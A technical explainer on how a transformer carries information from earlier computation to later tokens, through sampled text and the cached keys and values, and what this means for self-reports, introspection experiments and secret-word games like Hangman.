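# How a transformer can access its own earlier computation: sampled tokens and cached activations

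## What passes from one token to the next in a transformer

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats. Almost all large language models in use are transformers, a neural network design from 2017 in which a stack of layers processes each token using information from the tokens before it.

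A user may ask a transformer how it arrived at an answer, or whether it already had a word in mind three sentences before writing it. The reply may be a guess, but if it depends on the earlier computation, something must have carried information forward. This can happen in two ways. On the *token route*, the earlier computation changed which tokens the model wrote, and the model rereads them. On the *cached route*, the earlier computation left behind vectors, known as keys and values, which later computation reads even if the earlier computation did not affect which tokens were written. The difference matters when deciding how far to trust the reply. If the reply relies on the token route alone, a sufficiently able reader of the same text could have worked out everything it contains about the earlier computation.

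### One step of generation

If each word in the text "The capital of France is" is one token, the tokens occupy positions 1 to 5. A position means a token's place in the sequence together with all the computation the model does there. The model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each vocabulary entry. The vector for the token at position $t$, written $h_t^0$, is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each of the model's $L$ layers in turn computes an update from the stream and adds it back in, so $h_t^\ell$, the stream after layer $\ell$, is the sum of the embedding and the updates from the first $\ell$ layers at that position. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, draws the same network both as a conventional stack of blocks and as a residual stream.

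A layer has two parts. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, works on one position at a time and has no access to any other. Attention brings in information from other positions, and it is the only operation that does, as Laus, Verdun and colleagues explain in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026). In layer $\ell$ the model multiplies the incoming stream at every position by three matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value:

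$$q_t = h_t^{\ell-1}W_Q,\qquad k_t = h_t^{\ell-1}W_K,\qquad v_t = h_t^{\ell-1}W_V$$

It then compares the query at position $t$ with the key at each position $i$, turns the resulting scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the values:

$$a_{ti} = \frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad o_t=\sum_{i\le t}a_{ti}\,v_i\,W_O$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and $W_O$ is a fourth matrix that maps the result into the residual stream. The weights are positive and sum to one. With three positions available and scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the output consists mostly of the first position's value. The sums stop at $t$ because a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Real models run many such calculations in parallel in each layer, in units called heads, and add normalisation and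 position information that the formula leaves out.

After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by an output matrix $U$ and converts the scores into probabilities over the vocabulary:

$$p_t=\mathrm{softmax}(U h_t^L)$$

A sampler draws one token from $p_5$, say "Paris". That token becomes the input at position 6, where the model looks up its embedding and runs all the layers again.

For this second run the model needs the keys and values of positions 1 to 5 at every layer. It has already computed them, and the software keeps them in a store, the cache. The model fills the cache for a whole prompt in one parallel pass and afterwards adds the new position's keys and values at each step. Saving time is the reason for keeping them, since the model could rebuild the cache from the text. Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *Bottlenecked Transformers*, put the whole step into one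 line, which reads as follows with $C_t$ for the cache and $x_t$ for the token:

$$(C_t,\,h_t^L)=f(C_{t-1},\,x_t)$$

They also prove that the past text can affect what the model writes next only through the cache and the final state of the last position. In a standard transformer, the sampler uses that final state to draw $x_{t+1}$, and the model then discards the state. Only the cache and the sampled token therefore pass to the next step.

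The model chose "Paris" using the state at position 5, where the input is the word "is". At position 6, it processes "Paris" as input and chooses the next word. Given the same five preceding words, the keys and values at position 6 are the same whether the model sampled "Paris" or a person typed it. A report on whether the model meant to write "Paris" therefore has to draw on the keys and values cached at position 5 or earlier.

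### The depth rule

Each position has its own residual stream, which is never passed directly to another position. Instead, layer $\ell$ projects the stream it receives from layer $\ell-1$ into keys and values. Later positions read these through attention in their own layer $\ell$ and add the result to their own streams. Later positions can therefore read what layer $\ell$ writes at an earlier position only from layer $\ell+1$ onward.

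Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, write the rule as a set. The states at earlier positions that can influence layer $\ell$ at position $t$ are

$$\mathcal{R}(t,\ell)=\{(t',\ell'):\ t'<t,\ \ \ell'<\ell\}$$

that is, states from strictly lower layers. Not all of them arrive directly. The attention in layer 30 reads only the keys and values of layer 30, which come from the output of layer 29. A result from layer 12 gets there because the stream carried it upward at its own position, or because attention in some layer between 13 and 29 had already fetched it.

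The model never caches the last layer's output, because no further layer exists to turn it into keys and values. Anything computed only in the last layer can therefore reach later positions only through the sampled token. If the final probabilities were 0.52 for one word and 0.45 for another, the token would identify the chosen word but not the runner-up or the margin. In a model with 64 layers, later positions can still read the stream as it stood after layer 63, which may already contain much of the ranking. But they can read it only in layer 64, which leaves only that layer's MLP and the output matrix to process it.

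The same limit applies less severely to states from slightly lower layers. Later positions can read a result from layer 60 directly, from any distance and any number of times, but they have only four layers left in which to process it. Each relay from one position to another also uses up at least one layer, so a chain of relays starting from layer 60 can have at most four steps.

A token has no such handicap: its embedding enters at the bottom, and the full stack processes it. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write the two channels one above the other:

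$$\text{attention:}\quad h_i^{\ell}\to h_j^{\ell+1}\quad (i\le j)$$

$$\text{token:}\quad h_i^{L}\to p_i\to x_{i+1}\to h_{i+1}^{0}$$

Attention only ever moves information up. The token is the only way down.

Transformers are designed this way for training. Since no layer has to wait for the same layer or a higher one at an earlier position, hardware can process all positions of a training text at once, as Wang and colleagues explain. The constraint brings no benefit during generation, when the model works through the tokens in order anyway, and it can cause errors. Some questions need two steps, such as naming the birthplace of the author of a given book, and a model may complete the first step in so high a layer that too few remain for the second. Tirosh and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Biran and colleagues in which routing the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up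 to 66% of such failures. In those cases, the information existed but was not available to the layers that needed it. A self-report could fail in the same way if the relevant state is in the cache but in too high a layer for the report to use.

### Janus's count of paths

The best-known argument that transformers have access to their earlier computation comes from Janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, in a 2025 post on the social network X with the title "How information flows through transformers". Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, summarise the argument in a document that they placed in a model's prompt. A transformer, on this account, has two "information highways". The residual stream flows vertically, through the layers at one position. The keys and values flow horizontally, from earlier positions to later ones. Information can make its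 upward and rightward moves in any order, and the number of distinct paths that lead $n$ layers up and $m$ positions to the right is

$$C(m+n,\,n)=\frac{(m+n)!}{m!\,n!}$$

For $m=2$ and $n=1$ this gives $3!/(2!\,1!)=3$. Let the information start as a key and value in layer 10 at position 5, and let it end in what attention has gathered in layer 11 at position 7. The paths are these:

| Order of moves | In layer 10 | In layer 11 |
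|---|---|---|
| up, right, right | the information stays at position 5 | position 7 reads position 5 |
| right, up, right | position 6 reads position 5 | position 7 reads position 6 |
| right, right, up | position 7 reads position 5 | the information stays at position 7 |

Counting paths in single steps to the right gives the correct total even though attention can jump over any number of positions at once. Information makes one jump, possibly of length zero, in each of the $n+1$ layers along the way, and $C(m+n,n)$ is the number of ways to divide $m$ positions among $n+1$ jumps. Ten layers up and ten positions to the right allow 184,756 paths, and at the distances in an ordinary conversation the number soon exceeds that of atoms in the visible universe. The count omits some paths, since within each layer information can go through the MLP or bypass it on the residual stream.

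Janus concludes that it is wrong to say language models cannot, in principle, introspect on what they were doing while they produced earlier tokens. This conclusion about what the architecture permits follows from how its parts are connected, and a single route for information from earlier computation to later computation would be enough to support it. Janus treats how much trained models use this possibility as a separate question.

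The number of paths matters much less than it seems to, because it doesn't measure capacity. If a thousand paths all carry a copy of the same yes-or-no answer, only one bit arrives. All paths that leave a position in a given layer start with the same keys and values, and later branching cannot add to the information in them. The formula also doesn't depend on the model's weights. It gives the same result for a trained network, for one with random weights, and for one in which each value is a single number. The count also grows with distance, so if it did measure capacity, a model should have better access to a state a thousand positions back than to the one just before. Janus suggests that so much redundancy probably helps a model reconstruct earlier states faithfully. That is plausible because copies protect against loss along the way, though they cannot restore what the first projection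 left out.

### How much each route can carry

Capacity depends on widths, which differ between models. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, is a convenient example because Alibaba has published its dimensions. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) lists 64 layers, each with 40 query heads and 8 key-value heads. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which describes a programming version with the same architecture, gives a width of 5,120 numbers for the residual stream and 128 for each head. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ran their main experiment on the programming version, so these figures apply there too.

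| What the model passes on or holds | Size at one position |
|---|---|
| Sampled token | at most 17.2 bits |
| Residual stream after one layer | 5,120 numbers |
| Values in one layer | 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers |
| Keys in one layer | 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers |
| Cache across all layers | 64 × 2 × 8 × 128 = 131,072 numbers |

The first row is the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size. Hui and colleagues give the vocabulary as 151,646 tokens, while *Reviser* (2026), a paper on text editing, gives 152,064. Either figure yields 17.2 bits. This is the most a token can carry, and it carries that much only if the model gives every possible next token the same probability. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has the remaining 0.01, the sampled token carries 0.08 bits on average. But the information adds up across tokens, and a hundred of them could carry about 1,700 bits.

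At 16 bits per number, the precision in which the Qwen Team released the model, the cache takes up 2,097,152 bits per token, roughly 120,000 times the 17-bit ceiling for the token itself. This ratio compares storage, though, and the model may not use everything it stores. Laus and colleagues compressed the caches of two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, by a factor of about 5.8 and found almost no loss of accuracy on benchmarks of long documents, mathematics and general knowledge. Those tasks evidently did not need most of the stored bits. If the same factor held for the larger model, about 360,000 bits per token would remain, still far more than 17. None of the benchmarks included questions about the model's own earlier states, so the compression may have removed details that a self-report would need.

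The table is also relevant to another of Janus's claims, that values reach later positions without significant loss of dimension and so could make basically all of the stream's content at a given layer available to them. This is a fair description of attention in its original form, where every query head has its own key head and value head. In that form, Qwen2.5-32B's 40 heads of 128 numbers would give values 5,120 numbers wide, the full width of the stream. *Reviser* includes a model of this kind, with 32 heads of each sort and values as wide as its stream of 4,096. Qwen2.5-32B instead uses grouped-query attention, in which five query heads share one key head and one value head to save memory, so its values are 1,024 numbers wide, a fifth of the stream's width. A linear map from 5,120 numbers to 1,024 loses at least 4,096 dimensions, and two states that differ only along those dimensions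 produce identical values in that layer.

The true loss is probably smaller than four fifths. Keys carry another 1,024 numbers, although these only affect where attention goes. More importantly, each layer has its own projection and adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so information that layer 30 leaves out of its keys and values may still be in the stream when layer 31 computes its own. Five layers with suitably different projections could together pass on 5,120 dimensions, but whether training produces such projections has to be tested. The arithmetic supports a weaker claim than Janus's, which is that the cached route is very wide and that each layer in a model like this one passes on part of what is in the stream.

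### Earlier state, written tokens, later report

With three variables, we can describe what an experiment on self-reports has to separate. Let $S$ be the model's state at some earlier position, $W$ the tokens written between that state and the report, and $R$ the report.

```
  earlier state S  ------- cached route ------->  later report R
         |                                               ^
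         |                                               |
         +----------->  written tokens W  ---------------+
                           (token route)
```

The upper arrow represents many physical paths. It includes all three paths in Janus's small example, though the one through position 6 belongs only if the token there stays the same. Both arrows use the cache, because a model accesses a written word by attending to the keys and values at that word's position. The routes differ in whether the earlier state's influence had to pass through the identity of a sampled token. Suppose a change in the state at position 5 turns the next word from "Paris" into "Lyon", and a report at position 40 attends to position 6. That influence took the token route, even though it reached position 40 through the cache. If the word stays "Paris" and the report changes anyway, the influence took the cached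 route.

A self-report is *output-mediated* if it depends on the earlier state only through the tokens that the state caused the model to write. Once those tokens are fixed, no further change to the state makes any difference to the report. The *controlled direct effect*, a term from the statistics of cause and effect, is the change in the report when an experimenter alters the earlier state and keeps every token in between as it was. With $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ for setting a variable by intervention, the effect of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under a fixed text $w$ is

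$$\mathrm{CDE}(w)=E[R\mid \mathrm{do}(S=s',\,W=w)]-E[R\mid \mathrm{do}(S=s,\,W=w)]$$

In a hypothetical experiment, a model asked whether it was thinking of an animal answers "yes" in 10% of runs. When the experimenter adds an animal concept to its earlier state and lets it write freely, the figure rises to 70%. When the experimenter repeats the test with the written text held to its original wording, the figure rises only to 25%, so the controlled direct effect is 15 percentage points. The experimenter can credit the other 45 points to the token route only if the state has the same direct effect whatever the text is, and nothing guarantees that. A nonzero effect under a single text proves that the report is not purely output-mediated, but a zero effect under one text proves little, because the state might have a direct effect under another.

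Observing ordinary runs cannot show whether a model's earlier activations affect its later output other than through the text, because those activations are a function of the preceding text and never vary while all the text stays fixed. Testing this requires changing the activations directly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did so with concept injection, which means adding a vector that stands for a concept to a model's activations. They added the vector while the model processed a first exchange with fixed wording, removed it, and then asked the model whether a concept had been injected. They also supplied the opening of the answer and measured the probability of "yes" as the next token, because once a model has sampled the first few words itself, the rest of its answer can draw on those tokens. Since the text was identical in the runs with and without the injection, a difference in the probability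 of "yes" is a controlled direct effect.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, sets four conditions for counting a model's description of its own state as introspective awareness, though other writers use different criteria. The description must be accurate, depend causally on the state, and derive from an internal representation of that state rather than translate the state straight into words. The fourth condition, *internality*, makes what passes between tokens relevant to introspection. The state's influence on the description must be internal, and "it should not route through the model's sampled outputs". This is meant to exclude cases such as a model that researchers have steered towards some topic and that recognises its obsession by reading the first few sentences it writes.

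In the diagram, the internality condition allows influence through the upper arrow but not the lower one. This assumes that a self-report depends on the model's own output if and only if the influence takes the token route, which needs testing. A controlled direct effect above zero would be the natural evidence that a report meets the condition. Lindsey also adds a different requirement, that it must not be possible to infer the description from the model's prior outputs. The steered model may carry its topic in the cache and also have written three sentences about it. Its report could then depend on the cached state, with a clear controlled direct effect, even though any reader of those sentences could have given the same answer. How much the added requirement rules out depends on what counts as inferring a state from text, since the text is enough for the model to recompute its whole cache.

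## Deleting the cache and recomputing it from the text

Suppose an operator stops a model halfway through a reply and erases the cache. The operator then feeds the whole conversation back in, including the unfinished reply, and lets the model continue. If the cache held information that the text lacks, the continuation should differ from what the model would have written with the original cache.

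In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version of this test on six open-weight models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They ran each model once with its usual cache and once without a cache, reprocessing the entire text before every new token. Both runs always chose the most probable token, so the selection involved no randomness. For each model, the two runs produced the same 30 tokens, and the run without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

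### Why the rebuilt cache is the same

The keys and values at position 1 depend only on the first token and the model's weights. Those at position 2 depend on the first two tokens, and so on along the text. Adding a word at the end changes nothing before it, because no position attends to a later one. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, proves this layer by layer. With $\theta$ for the weights, the cache after $t$ tokens is a fixed function of the text:

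$$C_t = g_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The same text and weights therefore give mathematically identical caches, but the computed values can differ slightly. Computers round as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. In the 16-bit format FP16, numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 come in steps of 2, so $(2048+1)+1$ gives 2,048 because each added 1 is lost in rounding, while $2048+(1+1)$ gives 2,050. Software may add the same terms in a different order when it processes a whole prompt at once than when it works token by token.

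Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared cached and recomputed runs of three models on school mathematics problems. At 32-bit precision, the two methods always chose the same tokens. At 16-bit precision, about 1% of choices changed in the matching comparison, yet the paper's main result is that all 31,500 pairs of 16-bit runs diverged. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a 1.15% chance of a different token at each step would make about 77% of 128-token runs diverge, not all of them. Most of the pairs also diverged at the first generated token, although the model's states for the prompt are identical under both methods, so something besides rounding may have caused the divergence. The 32-bit result is more informative because it matches the mathematical prediction.

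On shared servers, the computed values can vary even when nobody deletes the cache. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (quoted on Willison's website) attributes most of this variation to server load, which determines how many requests the server processes together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that this number changes how the software splits up its sums. The resulting rounding differences come from the order of arithmetic and are not evidence that the original cache held more information about the conversation than the rebuilt one.

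### Lost information and repeated work

Many people conclude that the cache is only an optimisation and that the text is the model's whole memory. Qasim and colleagues call the cache "a speed optimisation and nothing more". In Shannon's theory, which measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty and ignores the cost of working things out, they are right. Given the text and the weights, no uncertainty about the cache remains:

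$$H(C_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_t,\theta)=0$$

A 2025 exchange concerned whether this settles what a model can remember. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Taylor Gordon Lunt argued that language models will reach a plateau, partly because they lose their intermediate states between tokens. In the comments, he granted that the cache is an optimisation and that no information is lost, since the tokens determine the output. But he objected that the feed-forward networks at a new token cannot access what the same networks computed at earlier tokens. If a line of reasoning had turned out to be a dead end, he argued, that fact would be available to the model later only if it had appeared in the output.

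The statistician Radford Neal replied that attention brings the results of earlier computation into the current computation layer after layer, and that models would perform atrociously without this. He agreed that the cache is in a sense "just" an optimisation, but denied that this supported Lunt's case. Lunt then narrowed his claim to the numbers inside a feed-forward network, which later positions cannot read. Neal accepted that, but pointed out that a network only one or two layers deep can easily recompute them from its inputs. Lunt answered that he had meant repeated computation, not lost information.

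The two disagreed much less by the end. Lunt's original claim was too strong, because later positions can read earlier results from the next layer up. He was right that some work remains inaccessible, a limit that *information flow in transformers* also describes. But he conceded more than he needed to, because even if every earlier result can in principle be recovered from the text, it still matters what has to recover it and with how many layers.

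In the deletion test, the software rebuilds the cache by running every layer again at every earlier position. The last position then attends to the results as before. The test therefore compares stored states with rebuilt ones, and the last position never has only the words to work from. In a 64-layer model, rebuilding the cache for 1,000 tokens takes 64,000 layer computations, and position 1,001 takes another 64.

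The order of the layers makes the shortage worse. Suppose a 64-layer model is answering a question about its earlier reasoning, and it needs the first 40 layers to work out which result the question concerns. If that result took 40 layers to compute at its own position, attention in layer 41 can fetch it from the cache in one step. Deriving it again from the words would take another 40 layers, and only 24 remain.

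### Usable information

*Usable information* is information that a reader with limited computation can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) introduces the idea with the example of coded messages intercepted from an enemy. The messages carry a lot of information about the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, but they are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them.

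To measure it, let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction rules that a reader can apply. The reader's remaining uncertainty about $Y$ after seeing $X$ is the lowest average penalty, in bits, that any of those rules achieves:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}E\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

Usable information is the drop in this quantity when the reader gets to see $X$ instead of nothing:

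$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, the result is Shannon's measure. Suppose instead that the reader can look at only one entry in the record. Let $X$ be the results of two fair coin tosses, and let $Y$ be whether they differ. Either toss alone leaves the odds at 50:50, so the usable information is $1-1=0$ bits. Shannon's measure gives 1 bit, because the two tosses together determine $Y$. If a third entry stating whether the tosses differ is added to the record, Shannon's measure stays at 1 bit, since the first two entries already implied the third. Usable information rises to 1 bit, because the reader can look at the new entry.

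The cache is computed from the text, just as the third entry is computed from the first two. In Shannon's theory, processing data can never add information, but *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that it can make existing information easier to use, which increases usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes this measure as "observer-relative". The cache adds no usable information for a reader who can rerun the whole model, but it may provide the answer to a position with 24 layers left.

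Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Speedup*, give some evidence that simple calculations can extract useful information from a cache. They averaged each token's cached vectors over the layers, measured how far and at what angle this average moved from one token to the next, and used these measurements to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. On a set of questions about theorems, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method scored 74.7 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The best of three scores based on the model's output probabilities reached 47.4. With the same model on a mathematics benchmark, the cache method's advantage was small, 64.4 against 62.7. With Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the output-probability scores were so far below chance that reversing them would have beaten the cache method. An outside program read the cache in all of these tests, so the tests don't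 show whether a model uses such information when it reports on itself.

### The cache as an exact internal state

In control theory, a system's internal state is what you need to know about its past to determine how it will respond to future inputs. Pakniyat proves that the cache meets this definition, as expressed by the update rule $(C_t,\,h_t^L)=f(C_{t-1},\,x_t)$.

This reverses the argument from redundancy. An operator who has the cache can delete the text, just as one who has the text can delete the cache, and the model will continue unchanged. The deletion test therefore can't show that the text is the real memory and the cache only a copy. While running, the model takes only the newest token from the text and gets everything earlier from the cache. Pakniyat also calls the cache a "minimal" summary of the past, but his proof doesn't establish that. The compression experiments of Laus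 and colleagues suggest that much of the cache could be removed with little effect.

### Text the model wrote and text it read

The update rule has no input for where a token came from, so what holds for a single typed word also holds for whole passages. Suppose one copy of a model receives a prompt and writes "The capital of France is Paris", while another copy receives the same prompt with that sentence already in place. Both copies have the same keys and values at every position. Qasim and colleagues say more generally that a model's next output depends on the states it holds, "independent of how that state was produced". If someone then asks each copy whether it meant to write "Paris", the copy that wrote the word and the copy that was given it will have the same probability of giving any particular answer.

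Recomputing the same activations requires the same preceding context, which in a chat includes markers that show whose turn it is. If a sentence from the model's turn is pasted into the user's turn, it follows a different marker and so produces different activations. But anyone who controls the input can insert the marker that opens the model's turn, which labels the text after it as the model's own whether or not the model wrote it.

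A model may still be able to guess whether it wrote a particular word. If the states just before the word assigned it a probability of one in a million, the word probably came from somewhere else. A copy that has only read the text can make the same guess from the same states, so the model is inferring authorship without a record of who wrote the word.

Rounding is a small exception. A model writes one token at a time but can read a prompt all at once, and Chodavarapu and Xu found that the two procedures can produce slightly different keys and values at 16-bit precision. The last digits may therefore contain a trace of whether the model wrote the text or read it. To use that trace, the model would have to distinguish it from differences caused by server load, which seems unlikely.

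The sampler's random draw leaves no trace in the states computed before it. Suppose the states at the word "is" lead to a probability of 0.7 for "Paris" and 0.3 for "a". The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes "Paris" if the number is below 0.7. It draws 0.42. The model computed the keys and values at "is" before the draw, so they would be the same if the number had been 0.9 and the model had written "a". Only the token shows which side of 0.7 the number fell on, and neither the cache nor the text records 0.42. If asked why it wrote "Paris" and not "a", the model may find in its cache a leaning towards one word or the other, but it cannot find the choice there because the sampler made it outside the network.

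### When text and cache come apart

The function $g_\theta$ takes only the text and the weights. The equivalence fails if something else has shaped the cache, or if part of what shaped it has since changed or gone missing. This can happen in at least four ways:

- An experimenter alters the activations, as in concept injection. The effects stay in the cache until someone reprocesses the text, which wipes them out. Xing and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Belitsky and colleagues that adds vectors directly to the cached keys and values once the model has read the prompt. It leads small models to reason at greater length.
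- The software drops early text but keeps the later part of the cache. Take "The river was high. She sat on the bank." The keys and values at "bank" may reflect the river even after the software has deleted the first sentence and its entries. Recomputing from the second sentence alone would lose that. Pakniyat's proof covers adding words at the end of a text, not removing them from the start.
- An operator changes the weights in the middle of a conversation. The old cache then contains results that the new model would not have computed from the same words. The proofs by Pakniyat and by Qasim and colleagues both assume fixed weights.
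- The software compresses the cache or evicts entries to save memory. Here the text contains more than the cache. When Qasim and colleagues tried five eviction methods on two small models, at most 28% of the tokens matched the output with a full cache, even when the methods kept three quarters of the entries. This probably overstates the damage, since one changed word early on can throw off all the words after it.

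Qasim and colleagues also report a failure in Gemma 3 4B that resembles a fifth case but seems to come from how they recomputed the cache. In that model, 29 of the 34 layers use a sliding window, so they attend only to recent positions. When the researchers recomputed keys and values without enforcing the window, accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the level of guessing. The same model had passed the 30-token test, so the failure doesn't seem to contradict the principle that the text determines the cache.

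An experiment on the cached route needs two runs with the same text but different earlier states. An unaltered model never produces these, apart from rounding differences, so the experimenter has to evict cache entries, change the weights or alter activations. Evicting an entry removes both the word and the results computed there, so a change in the model's report doesn't show which of them mattered. Changing the weights also changes how the model processes everything that follows. Altering activations is cleaner, because the experimenter can choose one change and leave the text and weights alone, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did, but the altered state may be one that no text would produce.

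Deleting the cache entries for part of the text avoids that problem. An experimenter could give the model two different openings of equal length in separate runs, each followed by the same sentence, then delete the opening's cache entries and ask the model which opening it had read. The model would have computed all the remaining states in the ordinary way, and the remaining text would be identical in both runs. If the model answered correctly more often than chance, the information must have come from the keys and values of the shared sentence.

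## A secret word the model never writes down

In the spelling game Hangman, a host thinks of a word and draws a blank for each letter, and a player guesses letters until the word is complete. A language model acting as host might reply "I have a word in mind" and print six underscores. Unless it wrote a word in hidden reasoning, no secret word appears in the text, and whether the model has chosen one depends on what is in the cache.

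Suppose the word is "planet". The model has chosen it only if the keys and values up to the last underscore single it out from other six-letter words and the later answers depend on them. When the user guesses "a", the model should say yes because of those keys and values. If an experimenter altered them to single out "puzzle" instead, the answer should change to no. If the model revealed "planet" in 30% of attempts from the same cache and "puzzle" in 20%, the cache would only rank the words, which is too weak to count as a choice.

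The model also can't choose the word at random the way a person might. The text determines the cache, so if two games have the same text so far, any secret word must be the same in both. For the model to choose different words, the texts must differ somewhere, even if only in the phrase it used to agree to play.

### Twenty questions

The view that the model has chosen nothing goes back to an older version of this case, the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argued that a chatbot told to think of an object will not commit to one, but will make up each answer on the spot to fit the previous ones. They describe all the objects that fit the answers so far as existing "in superposition", a set that shrinks with each answer.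 *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which presents a classroom version of the game, compares this to a variant described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which no object exists at the start and the questions gradually create one.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds support their view with a test that any user can run. The user gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply. Sometimes the model will name a different object that also fits every answer, which they argue could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. Both replies are generated from the same cache, so this is good evidence against a firm choice. Naming the same object every time would be weaker evidence for one, because the model may consistently favour that object among those that fit and select it only when asked.

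In a footnote, Shanahan and colleagues mention an easy remedy, which is for the model to record an object in a monologue hidden from the user or write it in encoded form in the visible dialogue. Either way, the model could read the object from those tokens in later turns.

### An impossibility theorem

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned this view into a theorem. Let $H_{t-1}$ be all the visible messages before round $t$, $x_t$ the user's new message and $y_t$ the reply. A *public-only agent* draws its reply from a distribution that depends on nothing else:

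$$y_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid H_{t-1},\,x_t)$$

A chat model without hidden notes fits this definition even though it has a cache, because the text determines what the cache contains.

The theorem concerns games in which the host picks a secret $s$ from a set of at least two and must then answer by a fixed rule, $R(s,H_{t-1},x_t)$. In Hangman, the rule gives the places where a guessed letter occurs in the word. An agent has *hidden-state consistency* if all its replies follow the rule for one fixed secret. It has *public underdetermination* if at least one other secret still fits the visible history until the game itself settles the answer. According to the theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both.

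The proof compares two secrets. Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e", which fits both "cake" and "game", and the user guesses "m". The host must say no if the secret is "cake" and yes if it is "game". The visible history is the same in both cases, so a public-only agent has the same distribution of replies in both. That distribution cannot always give the correct reply for both words. Randomising doesn't help, because a mixture of yes and no would sometimes be wrong whichever word was the secret.

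### A word fixed by the history

The theorem as worded is false, because its proof assumes that the secret could be either word after the same history. An agent whose secret word is always "planet" is a counterexample. It is public-only, since its replies depend only on the visible text. Its replies also all follow the rule for one fixed secret, and other words still fit until the player has guessed enough letters, so it has both properties. The proof does show that no public-only agent can correctly host both a game whose secret is "cake" and a game whose secret is "game" after identical histories.

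A public-only agent can also vary its word rather than always picking "planet". It could choose from a list of 1,000 words according to the exact wording of the opening messages, including its own sampled reply. A user would see different words in different games and could not predict them without knowing the agent's method, but anyone who could run the agent could compute the word from the text. The visible history would contain the secret, but it would not be usable information for most readers because they could not extract it.

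A transformer could play this way by working out the word while it processes the opening and reading it from the cache later, or by working out the same word afresh for each question. The architecture allows both methods, and there is evidence that models can cache plans for words they have not yet written. The theorem therefore cannot predict how consistently a given model plays Hangman, so this has to be measured.

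### Forked games of Hangman

Baldelli and colleagues tested four open-weight models that reason in writing before they answer: OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 32 and 235 billion. A simple program played against them, guessing common letters more often than rare ones. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. The five candidates were the revealed word and four others that fit the board and contained none of the letters already ruled out. To pass, a model had to confirm the revealed word and reject the other four.

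Each model played 50 games under each condition. In the first condition, the researchers deleted the model's reasoning after every turn and kept only the public text. In the second, they kept all the reasoning. In the third, they ran the model a second time each turn to update a private note, usually under 100 tokens.

| Model | Public text only | Reasoning kept | Private note kept |
|---|---|---|---|
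| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 94% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% | 82% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% | 94% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% | 98% | 100% |

Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of the dialogue, scored between 0% and 14%. They could store only the visible messages, which did not contain the word.

The researchers sorted the failures into four kinds. In *leakage*, the model gave the word away before the reveal. In *over-confirmation*, it said yes to the revealed word and at least one other. In *state substitution*, it denied the revealed word but accepted a different one. In *all denial*, it rejected all five words. With only the public text, GPT-OSS 20B typically rejected all five, while GPT-OSS 120B more often accepted several.

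The scores in the first column are close to what guessing would produce. If a model answers yes to each candidate with probability $q$, independently in each branch, it passes with probability $q(1-q)^4$. The maximum is 8.2%, or about four games in 50, at $q=0.2$. The two best models passed six. GPT-OSS 120B passed between 8% and 18% of games when the researchers repeated the test with forks after two, four, six and eight turns, so forking after four turns does not explain the low scores.

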